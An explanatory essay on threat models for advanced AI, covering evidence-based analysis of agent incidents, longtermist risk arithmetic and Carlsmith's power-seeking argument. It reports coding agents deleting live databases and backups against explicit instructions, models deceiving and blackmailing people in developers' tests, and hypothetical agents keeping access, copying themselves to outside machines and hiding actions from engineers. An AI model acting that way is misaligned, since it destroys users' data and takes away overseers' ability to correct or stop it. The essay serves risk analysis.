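# Evidence-based and longtermist threat models for advanced AI

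## What a threat model is and two ways to build one

A threat model describes what could cause a harm, by which route, under which conditions and against which defences. The term comes from computer security, where engineers write threat models to find a system's weak points before an attacker does. Researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now use the term much more broadly, for harms as different as a wiped database, an engineered pandemic and human extinction.

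Researchers build threat models for advanced AI in two ways. An evidence-based threat model starts from what has already happened in incidents, experiments or ordinary use, and describes what could follow. Longtermist risk analysis, which ranks risks largely by their effect on the whole future of humanity, usually starts with the worst outcome and works backward to how it could come about.

### The parts of a threat model

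The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen security and privacy practitioners, reduces threat modeling to four questions: what the team is building, what could go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did enough. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes threat modeling as a form of risk assessment that covers both attack and defense.

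In a house burglary, for example, the source of harm is a burglar, whose capability is picking cheap locks. The route is through the front door, and the target is a drawer of jewellery. The conditions are an empty house and a dark street, and the defences are the lock, the door and perhaps an alarm. Microsoft's *Security Briefs* uses a similar example to show that the order in which an owner addresses threats matters. The owner first fits a lock, then a better lock and a solid door, then an alarm, and only then worries that someone might cut the alarm's wire.

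In technology, "threat" means an action that can cause harm, but some security specialists also use it for the person behind the action, as Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* points out. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses "risk pathway modeling" instead of "threat modeling" because some AI risks have no clear attacker. Most writers on AI have kept the older term and apply it to almost any source of harm, such as a criminal, a careless firm, the AI system itself, or competition that pushes everyone to cut corners.

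### Working forward from failures

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that can act through software tools as well as answer questions. By late 2026, agents often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they work alone or in large teams. Companies let them write and deploy code, run commands on servers and manage cloud accounts.

Suppose a company gives one of these agents authority over its computer systems. The agent fixes faults, deploys code and looks after the customer database, and it can use any credentials it finds in the company's files. Two engineers supervise it, mostly by reading its logs after something has gone wrong.

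Someone building the threat model from evidence would look for companies that have already tried this, such as PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single call to the cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them, as Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*.

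The fullest account of how the deletion happened is *AI Agent Deletes Production Database in Nine Seconds and Apologizes*, by the security vendor PointGuard AI. The agent met an obstacle while working in the staging environment, which is used for testing. It then deleted a storage volume, using an access token that someone had created for the unrelated job of managing web domains. The deletion required no confirmation, and the same operation erased the backups. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's incident database entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

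Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, later asked the agent to explain itself and published the reply. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the reply described skipped checks and guesses about which environment the command would affect. The reply is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model will produce a plausible explanation on request whether or not it matches the process that led to the action. The facts about permissions are stronger evidence, but the press reports rely heavily on Crane's own account, so several articles amount to roughly one source.

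In another case, in July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit reportedly deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze on changes to live systems (Fortune, 2025). Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells data security, and nobody can calculate a failure rate from its count without knowing how many agents ran without trouble. Still, that many cases make it hard to treat the PocketOS incident as a freak event.

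In the company's forward model, the source of harm is the agent itself, working on a routine task. It needs little capability, since one valid command is enough. The route leads from an obstacle, through a credential left within reach, to a destructive command, and the target is the customer data. The conditions that matter are a credential with more permissions than the task requires and backups that the same command can destroy. A written instruction failed as a defence at PocketOS, and a declared freeze failed in the Replit case. The company should therefore rely on narrow permissions, human confirmation for deletions, and backups under a separate account, because the agent cannot bypass them by persuasion or by mistake.

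### Accident, misuse and misalignment

Chin notes that writers on AI risk often sort harms by intent into accidents and misuse. An accident is a harm that nobody wanted, while misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. Misalignment, the dominant term in the literature on loss of control, means that an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user without anyone wanting the harm.

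These categories overlap. The PocketOS incident was an accident and also a small case of misalignment, because the agent broke an explicit instruction. If an engineer had typed the wrong database name and the agent had deleted the database the engineer named, that would have been an accident without misalignment. It would have been misuse if a resentful employee had told the agent to wipe everything and the agent had complied, since it would have worked as its user intended.

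Misuse and unintentional harm call for different defences. Against misuse, Chin lists customer identity checks and systems that detect malicious requests. Neither would have helped PocketOS, because the user was legitimate and the request was innocent. For unintentional harm, Chin recommends clearer accountability and analysis of past incidents, which is roughly what the forward model above does.

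### Working back from a permanent loss of control

The size of a harm is separate from the intent behind it. Chin defines a catastrophic risk as one of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. On these definitions, every existential risk is catastrophic, but not every catastrophic risk is existential. Humanity could recover from a pandemic that killed a hundred million people, for example. Some definitions of existential risk are broader, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, quoted in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which covers the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life", which need not be human. In practice, in most of the literature, the term means human extinction or some permanent and drastic loss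 short of it.

Permanent loss of control belongs to the second group. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) call it permanent human disempowerment, which means that humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation and has no realistic way to regain it, though people might survive and even prosper.

The second model of the company starts with people having permanently lost control of the AI systems that run their firms and governments, and works backward to what must have been true just before. Nobody could switch the systems off, replace them or overrule them. A takeover could have caused this, if agents kept their access against the wishes of the people in charge, say by running copies on outside machines, and every attempt to remove them failed. Dependence could also have caused it, without any agent resisting, if too many firms had let go of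 the people who knew how to do the work. Stopping the agents would then have meant stopping payments, deliveries and the power supply.

The company with its two engineers is an earlier point on both routes. For a takeover, its agent must be able to plan far ahead and conceal what it is doing, it must tend to hold on to access (the usual argument is that access and resources help with almost any goal), and the engineers must miss the signs in the logs. For dependence, the agent only needs to be good at its job. The engineers leave, nobody replaces them, and after some years no one at the company could run the database without the agent. The same thing then has to happen across much of the economy.

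The method resembles the "attack trees" that security engineers have drawn since the 1990s, with the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of reaching it as branches. In the AI case, the target is people's ability to correct the systems they use, so the defences change to staff who can still run the business by hand, rehearsed shutdowns, and more than one supplier. The forward model would be unlikely to produce that list, because no database deletion has ever depended on whether a firm had kept its engineers.

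The backward model is weak because many of its links rest on argument alone. Sienicki and Sienicki, who give no probability of extinction, argue that each step needs its own empirical or theoretical support and that evidence for one step does not carry over to the rest. By that standard, the PocketOS incident supports only one link, that an agent can exceed its instructions when it has the access to do so. It does not support the claim that agents will conceal what they do, and the damage was not permanent, since the service came back.

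The rule about fitting the lock is good advice for a homeowner, who can still buy a lock after the first burglary. But it assumes that failures become visible and that people survive them to make repairs. After a permanent loss of control, by definition, they can't make those repairs. Someone who reasons back from disaster, however, can always imagine one more cut wire and has no incident reports to help them decide when to stop. For this company, the two models agree on quite a lot. Narrow permissions would have saved the PocketOS database and would also make a takeover harder, though they would do nothing about dependence.

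### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about AI risk often treat three separate questions as one: how far off the harm is, how much weight future generations should get, and how good the evidence is. They contrast present harms, supported by solid evidence, with speculation about distant harms to people not yet born.

A risk can be near-term and still poorly evidenced. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade. This estimate is one expert's judgement, and there are no past extinctions caused by AI to check it against.

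A risk can also be distant and well evidenced. Sea levels will keep rising for centuries after the climate stops warming, because the deep ocean and the ice sheets respond slowly. Physics, tide gauges and the geological record all support this. There is little need to argue about the evidence for the general trend, so how much to spend now on protecting people in the year 2400 depends mostly on how much those people count. Longtermism, the view that the long-run future should weigh heavily in present choices, is one answer to that question.

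Taking Hubinger's estimate seriously doesn't require longtermism. More than eight billion people are alive now, so a 10 percent chance of extinction means over 800 million expected deaths among them. Someone who believed that number would consider it a top priority even if they gave future generations no weight. Reasoning back from disaster doesn't require longtermism either. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) starts from scenarios in which all or almost all humans die, and those deaths would be terrible regardless of the effect on future generations.

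Franzen, a technology journalist, rejects the alarm because Franzen is more afraid of people who use AI to oppress and kill other people. This is a disagreement about the source of harm, and two people could have it while agreeing on timing and on what they owe to future generations. The wider public dispute is about plausibility, and it has intensified since several AI executives endorsed slower development for safety, according to Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios That Researchers Say* (2026).

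### A field without an agreed catalogue

Researchers have no standard list of the ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes a large database of AI risks in general, but there are competing schemes for classifying existential threat models. Critch and Tsimerman classify the ways everyone dies, while Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) classify the ways humanity survives. Their paper, *AI Survival Stories*, starts with the argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity, then sorts the survival stories by which of these two premises fails. The older *Threat Model Literature Review* discusses the strengths and weaknesses of individual threat models, but covers only misaligned AI.

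Specialists disagree about the threats themselves as well as how to categorize them. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety*. Many named a takeover by misaligned AI as the main threat, but more of them opposed the standard views than McLean had expected.

*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and reaches a harsher judgement, that the debate is fragmented and full of bold and often unsupported claims. It argues that attention should move from the worst imaginable consequences to how institutions actually embed AI. The finding deserves weight, but the search dates from September 2024, before the agent failures described above. It also covered only journals in two academic indexes, on the reasonable ground that peer review should filter for quality, and so left out the blogs and forums where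 much of the threat modelling happens.

*Solving the Right Problem*, from the Existential Risk Observatory, sets out the plan for a broader systematic review that is now under way. The Observatory is running the review with the research group MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that called in 2023 for a pause in training AI systems. The team wants to know which threat models of existential AI risk exist and which frameworks people use to classify them. It searched academic databases and the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety, under a protocol it registered in advance, and has asked experts for anything the search missed.

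The case for the project is that researchers talk past one another. The Observatory's 2026 post, *Open internship position + call for collaborations on threat model-dependent alignment*, notes that many leading researchers agree AI could cause human extinction but disagree sharply about how. Some have in mind a system that improves itself and takes over, others a gradual disempowerment, and they often don't say which they mean. At the company with the agent, a consultant who feared takeover would test the agent for concealment, while one who feared dependence would tell the firm to keep its engineers. Both would call their advice "preventing loss of control". The Observatory plans to look for consensus on the main disputes after it completes its literature review. As of early December 2026, the team had published no results. It was still reviewing its list of candidate documents and had published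 a call for more.

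## Longtermism and the arithmetic of very large stakes

Suppose a government could cut the chance of human extinction this century by one in a million. Multiplying that reduction by the roughly eight billion people alive today gives about 8,000 lives saved in expectation. If 10¹⁶ people have yet to be born and we count them too, the expected number rises to about ten billion. Longtermist risk analysis differs from ordinary risk analysis mostly in counting these future people.

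An estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives is low by the standards of this literature. Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, long enough for 10¹⁶ people to live if the population stays at one billion and each person lives for a century.

### The argument and its numbers

Nick Bostrom made the case in 2013 in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, and Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, worked it out more rigorously. The premises are roughly these:

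- People count equally, whenever they live.
- A future with more good lives in it is better, other things being equal.
- The future could contain a vast number of people.
- Some actions available now change the chance that those people exist, or how well they live, and the effect lasts.

If the stakes are very large and decision-makers should compare options by their expected value, then even a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth an enormous amount.

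Giving future lives equal weight rules out discounting them merely because they come later. Greaves and MacAskill concede that the argument fails with even a modest discount of this kind. At 1 percent a year, an endless future with ten billion lives a century, or 100 million a year, is worth only ten billion lives today, and the value of a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk falls back to about 10,000 lives. Most moral philosophers reject such a discount, though economists are more divided.

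The premise that it is better for more good lives to exist is harder to defend. Many people think that nobody loses anything by never being born, so extinction is terrible only for those who die in it. Greaves and MacAskill respond with two AI scenarios that don't depend on the premise. A superintelligent system might take over, or an authoritarian ruler might use one to entrench an ideology permanently. In both cases a huge population, perhaps mostly of digital minds, could still follow, and people who reject the premise can still care how well those lives go.

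Most consequences of present actions fade or become impossible to trace. Greaves and MacAskill are interested in the exceptions, "persistent states" that the world might enter soon and then stay in for a very long time. Extinction is the obvious example, and rule by an AI system that can copy itself indefinitely could be another.

"The Case for Strong Longtermism" uses distributing antimalarial bednets as its benchmark for near-term good, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The paper compares this with three kinds of longtermist spending, using three estimates of the number of future people.

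| Expected lives saved per $100 | 10¹⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ future people | 10²⁴ future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

Of the interventions compared, only AI safety work is more cost-effective than bednets on the most cautious estimate of the future's size. It also has the least evidence behind it. Astronomers have tracked nearly all the large asteroids near Earth, whereas Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists for the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. They assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1 percent and that $1 billion of careful spending would avert 1 percent of such catastrophes. Together, these assumptions imply that $1 billion would lower the chance of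 an AI catastrophe this century by at least one in 100,000.

If only the eight billion people now alive count, the same assumptions imply that AI safety saves 0.008 lives per $100, about a third of what bednets achieve. But if the risk is 1 percent, the bottom of the range that Greaves and MacAskill take from expert judgement, AI safety saves three times as many lives per dollar as bednets, even without counting future people. For AI, then, the estimate of risk can matter as much as the moral view about future people. The guess about what $1 billion achieves also dates from a time when the field had very little money, and Greaves and MacAskill say that this neglect is crucial to their argument.

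### Thorstad's objection

All three columns of the table are based on an assumed size of the future. The philosopher David Thorstad asks how large the future can be if humanity keeps facing the risks that worry longtermists today. His objection is awkward for longtermists because it accepts their ethics and their use of expected value.

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts from a simple model that the philosopher Toby Ord had used. Each century of human existence has value v, and each carries the same probability r of extinction, after which there is no more value. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

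v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

The whole future is worth as much as four centuries like this one if the risk is 20 percent per century, and 999 if the risk is 0.1 percent.

Now suppose someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later centuries as they were. The risk falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of getting through the century rises by fr. Getting through is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which adds up to v/r. The gain is therefore

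fr × v/r = fv.

The risk level r cancels out. When r is high, removing a tenth of it is more likely to save the world, but the world can then be expected to survive for less time. Halving one century's risk from 20 to 10 percent is worth exactly as much as halving it from 2 to 1 percent, and eliminating it gains one century's worth of value.

In this model, the one-in-a-million cut gains a millionth of v/r. With ten billion lives per century and a 20 percent risk per century, that is 50,000 lives, which is much closer to the 8,000 from the people-now-alive calculation than to ten billion. The gain would reach ten billion only if the risk were about one in a million per century and stayed there. Anyone who believes in both a 20 percent risk this century and 10¹⁶ future lives must therefore expect the risk to fall a very long way.

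Thorstad tries several ways of keeping the value of risk reduction large without such a fall in risk. If the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from now, a 10 percent cut in this century's risk, starting from 20 percent, gains 4.5v. With cubic growth, which might happen if settlers spread through space in every direction, the gain is about 60v. In the original model, even cutting the risk by 10 percent in every century forever gains only five-ninths of v.

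### If the danger passes

The best reply is that humanity is living through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils. New technology has made the present dangerous, and people will either learn to manage it or die out. Suppose the risk stays at r for N centuries and then drops to a much lower level, s. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk now gains

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s.

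The part before the plus sign can never exceed v, so any large value must come from the part after it, which is the improved chance of reaching the safe period multiplied by the value of being there. For that to be large, the dangerous period must be short and the later risk must be tiny. If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1 percent, a 10 percent cut from a starting risk of 20 percent is worth 16v. If the danger lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth only 0.4v, because humanity probably won't survive them whatever anyone does now. If the danger lasts two centuries but the later risk is 1 percent, the cut is worth 1.6v.

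Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk unconvincing. Ord and Sagan hope that humanity will grow wiser, but neither explains how wisdom would reduce the risk by enough. Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk this century at only one in 10,000, compared with one in six for existential risk overall. A superintelligent machine that controlled the Earth would have little trouble overpowering a few colonists on Mars. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has a more serious argument, based on a growth model in which richer societies spend more and more on safety until the risk fades. Thorstad replies that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, while most pessimists blame technology, and that it assumes societies allocate their resources optimally.

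Advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage every other risk. For AI, this is the most important reason to think the period will end, but Thorstad mentions it only in a footnote and sets it aside as too difficult to settle in one paper. If it is right, the danger could be over within decades and the later risk could be very low, as the reply to Thorstad requires. But Greaves and MacAskill fear a single entity in permanent control in their scenario of the entrenched ruler, so the development that makes the future long could also make it bad.

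Longtermists can also answer Thorstad without showing that the risk will fall. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that, with so much uncertainty, it would be overconfident to assign a very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. The model partly supports this. Suppose someone gives only a 10 percent chance to a danger that lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01 percent, and a 90 percent chance to a constant risk of 20 percent. A 10 percent cut in this century's risk is still worth about 16v, because it would be worth 160v in the favourable case. So weak evidence for a time of perils doesn't defeat the longtermist case. A time of perils would have to be very improbable. But 16 centuries of human life is far from an astronomical sum, and longtermists have to rely on longer and less likely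 futures to reach one.

### When the least likely futures dominate

Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of the number of future people already shows this leaning. They note that a 0.01 percent chance of filling the Milky Way adds at least 10³² lives to the expected number, so the probabilities of all the smaller futures hardly matter. Bostrom went further, arguing that given just a 1 percent chance of 10⁵⁴ future people, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth far more than saving a billion lives.

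Philosophers call the willingness to follow such sums "fanaticism". The standard illustration is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger claims to be a wizard and offers a thousand quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the promised reward is so large that the expected value still favours handing over the wallet. If budgets were set this way, any project with some story connecting it to the survival of humanity could rank above any project without one, and no realistic amount of contrary evidence would lower the story's probability enough to change the ranking.

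Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail, and they have two replies. One is that avoiding fanaticism also has implausible consequences. They describe a chain of gambles that begins with a large, certain benefit. At each step the probability of winning falls very slightly and the prize grows enormously. Anyone who accepts every step ends up preferring a minute chance of a gigantic prize to the certain benefit, but refusing a step means holding that no prize, however big, could make up for a tiny fall in probability at that point, which also seems wrong.

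Greaves and MacAskill also reply that the probabilities aren't so small. If $1 billion cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by one in 100,000, that is ten times a cyclist's chance of dying on a 35-mile ride, which is one in a million, and wearing a helmet against that risk isn't considered fanatical. This reply works for a government, but they admit that it works less well for a donor with $10,000, whose share of the effect is one in ten billion. I would give the reply more weight, because a rule that let each of 100,000 donors ignore their share would also let them all pass up a benefit they could see was worth having together.

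Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that assigning a high probability to AI risk only sidesteps the problem, since it gives no guidance on risks that really are remote. They suggest a plausibility threshold below which a risk gets no serious resources. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but people would at least have to argue about how a disaster could happen before multiplying its probability by its size. A one-in-a-million cut in risk is the chance that a project helps minus the chance that it backfires, and when both are guesses, the result could easily be negative. Greaves and MacAskill think it too pessimistic to suppose that AI safety work is as likely to do harm as good. That seems reasonable for the field as a whole, but less so for any particular project.

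### Whose values are in the sum

Cremer and Kemp's main complaint, first published in 2021, is that the study of existential risk has contested values built into its methods. They trace the field to a "techno-utopian approach" that combines strong longtermism, total utilitarianism (the view that more total welfare is always better) and transhumanism (which sees value in humans becoming something more than human).

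Their best example is Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity". By this definition, a humanity that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology would have suffered the same kind of disaster as one that died out in a nuclear war. Few people would agree. Ord's later definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, avoids that result by leaving "potential" open until humanity has had time to reflect on it, but listing the threats to that potential requires some idea of what it is.

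These values also affect the advice. Cremer and Kemp point out that Ord rates AI as the largest existential risk of the century, yet recommends research into safe advanced AI over delaying or stopping its development. They suspect this recommendation rests on an assumption that the technology is coming anyway, or that a future without it would be a failure. They also worry about what frightened governments do. The threat of nuclear war led the United States to give one person the power to launch its nuclear weapons, and governments could use the threat of extinction to justify more extreme measures.

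Longtermists can reply that an unpopular view may still be true, which Cremer and Kemp accept. Greaves and MacAskill also argue that their conclusion doesn't depend on utilitarianism, because under any sensible morality people are obliged to do more when the stakes are very high. Cremer and Kemp think this argument explains why people with many different moral views would care about extinction, but doesn't show that nearly all value lies in the far future.

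Cremer and Kemp have the stronger argument on definitions. They propose studying what could cause extinction separately from the ethics of how bad extinction would be. Analysts lose nothing of value by doing this, and it stops them from hiding value judgements inside probabilities. Their complaint that the field hardly considers stopping a technology is less accurate now, given the later calls for a pause or slower development. The wider criticism persists, though. The unsupported claims that Bareis and colleagues found included speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points.

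### The case without future generations

In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) argue that governments can justify a good deal of catastrophe prevention without relying on these heavily contested values. They apply the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already use for road safety and pollution, and they define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people.

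They use Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to derive a 17 percent chance of such a catastrophe within a century, or about 1.85 percent within a decade. They consider a package of measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and assume it would cut the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points, saving about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80 percent of the discounted benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive.

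Most of these choices are cautious, since a higher value per life or a lower discount rate would strengthen the result. The exception is the 0.1-point cut in risk, which rests on Shulman and Thornley's judgement that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand worlds like this one. The package breaks even at about 0.06 points, so the margin for error is not large. They have better evidence for pandemics. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics of that size come about once a century, which is enough to justify their pandemic measures without forecasting an unprecedented event. There is no such record for AI, but its share of the package is small, at most $10 billion, and on the same assumptions that sum would pay for itself by cutting the decade's risk by about one in 65,000.

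Shulman and Thornley, who want longtermists to adopt this approach in politics, think the longtermist argument would justify unacceptable policies. A government that fully followed it might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, and voters would soon remove that government. They also expect the extra spending to achieve little, because the best measures would already have passed an ordinary cost-benefit test and each new measure has less risk left to remove.

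Longtermism therefore has a smaller role in public policy. It gives a reason to fund measures that do little for people now alive, such as refuges from which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for the sake of future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on such measures. Longtermism also changes which risks take priority. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5 percent and the chance that nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's potential at 0.1 percent, so someone concerned mainly with the far future would move money from preventing nuclear war towards reducing the risks from AI and pandemics.

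Longtermism may have more to add for AI outcomes that kill nobody. Shulman and Thornley count deaths, so their method would put almost no value on preventing a permanent but comfortable dependence on AI. The case for spending money to prevent it has to rest on how it would affect people born into such a world, or on how much people alive today care about governing themselves.

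## The argument that AI systems will seek power

Greaves and MacAskill took their probability of an AI catastrophe from expert judgement. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to derive one from a six-premise argument. He put a probability on each premise so that anyone who disagreed could say which premise they disputed.

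The argument concerns AI systems that resist correction. An AI system might try to spread, because money, access and computing power help with almost any goal. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. For example, an agent that needs its credentials to keep a company's customer database running has a reason to hold on to them, even if nobody told it to value credentials. Agents with very different final goals therefore have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones, which researchers call instrumental convergence.

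### Six premises

Carlsmith is worried about systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand how gaining or losing power would affect those plans. The premises about these systems, all for the period up to 2070, are roughly as follows:

1. Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build them.
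2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Disempowerment: the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
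6. Catastrophe: this loss is an existential catastrophe.

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. The figure for disempowerment, for example, is the chance that people permanently lose power in a world where misaligned AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage. Multiplying the original figures gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05,

or about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith called the estimate highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent.

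The 40 percent estimate for disempowerment reflects considerable faith in people's ability to respond. Carlsmith expects that serious failures would lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors. But the response could come too late if AI systems were doing AI research and improving very quickly. It could also fail because safe systems cost more or do less, which puts careful developers at a disadvantage. And a misaligned system might behave well for years after its release, until an open bid for power was worth the risk.

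On the last premise, Carlsmith thinks that sharing power with AI systems might turn out to be right, but that people should choose it knowingly and not have it forced on them by systems they have lost control of.

### The superforecasters' answers

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. Open Philanthropy paid for the exercise. The table shows their median answers from May beside the original figures, with the running product after each premise.

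| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Running product | Superforecasters, 2023 | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic about the first half of the argument. They thought it twice as likely that the world would have powerful planning systems, strong reasons to deploy them and a hard alignment problem. When the probability of high-impact failures is included, the two products are close. The answers differ most on disempowerment, by a factor of eight. If the superforecasters had answered 40 percent on disempowerment and changed nothing else, their final product would have been 1.7 percent.

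The forecasters also disagreed with Carlsmith about whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, but that is partly a moral question, and a good forecasting record doesn't give anyone special authority on it.

The superforecasters' reported probability for the whole argument was 1 percent, about five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. These figures can differ without any arithmetic error. Suppose three people consider two premises. Ann gives them 10 and 80 percent, Ben gives them 80 and 10 percent, and Carla gives both 5 percent. The median for each premise is 10 percent, so the product of the medians is 1 percent. But Ann's and Ben's own figures each multiply to 8 percent and Carla's to 0.25 percent, so the median for the whole argument is 8 percent. People may also give an overall probability that differs from the product of their own figures,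 especially if they suspect the product is too low.

Part of the disagreement with Carlsmith may be about timing. On separate questions, the superforecasters gave a 40 percent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) by 2070. They gave a 6 percent chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200 if AGI arrived by 2070. These answers imply at least a 2.4 percent chance of such a catastrophe by 2200. That is well above 1 percent, but it allows 130 more years for the catastrophe to happen.

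Both sets of figures are now out of date, and later events bear mostly on the timelines and incentives premises. AI agents already handle long programming jobs, and companies such as PocketOS have given them access to live systems. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported that AI was writing much of the company's code and already speeding up work on the next generation of models. Setting timelines and incentives to 100 percent and leaving the other premises unchanged would raise Carlsmith's product to about 10 percent and the superforecasters' to only 0.3 percent. The early arrival of advanced AI could also make the later premises more likely, because it would leave less time to solve the alignment problem.

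Models have deceived and blackmailed people in their developers' tests, which is some evidence on alignment difficulty too. It shows that training doesn't reliably produce the intended behaviour, but not how hard the fault will be to remove. No AI system has caused anywhere near a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. So there is least evidence so far on the premises about which the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagree most.

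### Whether six steps are too many

Nate Soares, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the number of premises lowers the estimate. He thinks that people who want to sound reasonably uncertain will put each premise somewhere near even odds. At even odds, six premises give about 1.6 percent and three give 12.5 percent, almost regardless of the subject. The 5 percent estimate falls between the two, and Soares suspects that it reflects this habit more than anything about AI.

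Estimating the probability of each premise in isolation and multiplying the results gives too low an answer when the premises tend to be true or false together. Suppose AI is equally likely to be very dangerous, in which case each of the six premises has a 95 percent chance of being true, or fairly safe, in which case each has a 5 percent chance. Each premise considered in isolation then has a 50 percent chance, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6 percent. But the chance that all six are true is 37 percent, nearly all of it from the dangerous case. If the first premise is true, the dangerous case becomes much more likely, so the probability of each later premise rises to 90 percent or more.

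Carlsmith's figures are supposed to take this into account already, since each one assumes the earlier premises. Soares objects that people rarely adjust far enough. In an exchange published with the comments, Carlsmith replied that some claims do have many separate parts. The chance of winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack should be tiny, and splitting it into steps helps people see why. He thought the case for an AI catastrophe needs at least three fairly separate claims: that AI arrives, that alignment is hard and that people fail to cope. But he accepted part of the criticism and was considering a higher figure for disempowerment, because if AI does a trillion dollars of damage, it could probably do much worse.

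Soares's own estimates suggest that the number of premises matters less than he says. He got 77 percent with three premises and 69 percent with six. Someone who thinks the danger is high can still reach a high estimate with six premises, so most of the gap between 5 and 77 percent must come from different beliefs about AI.

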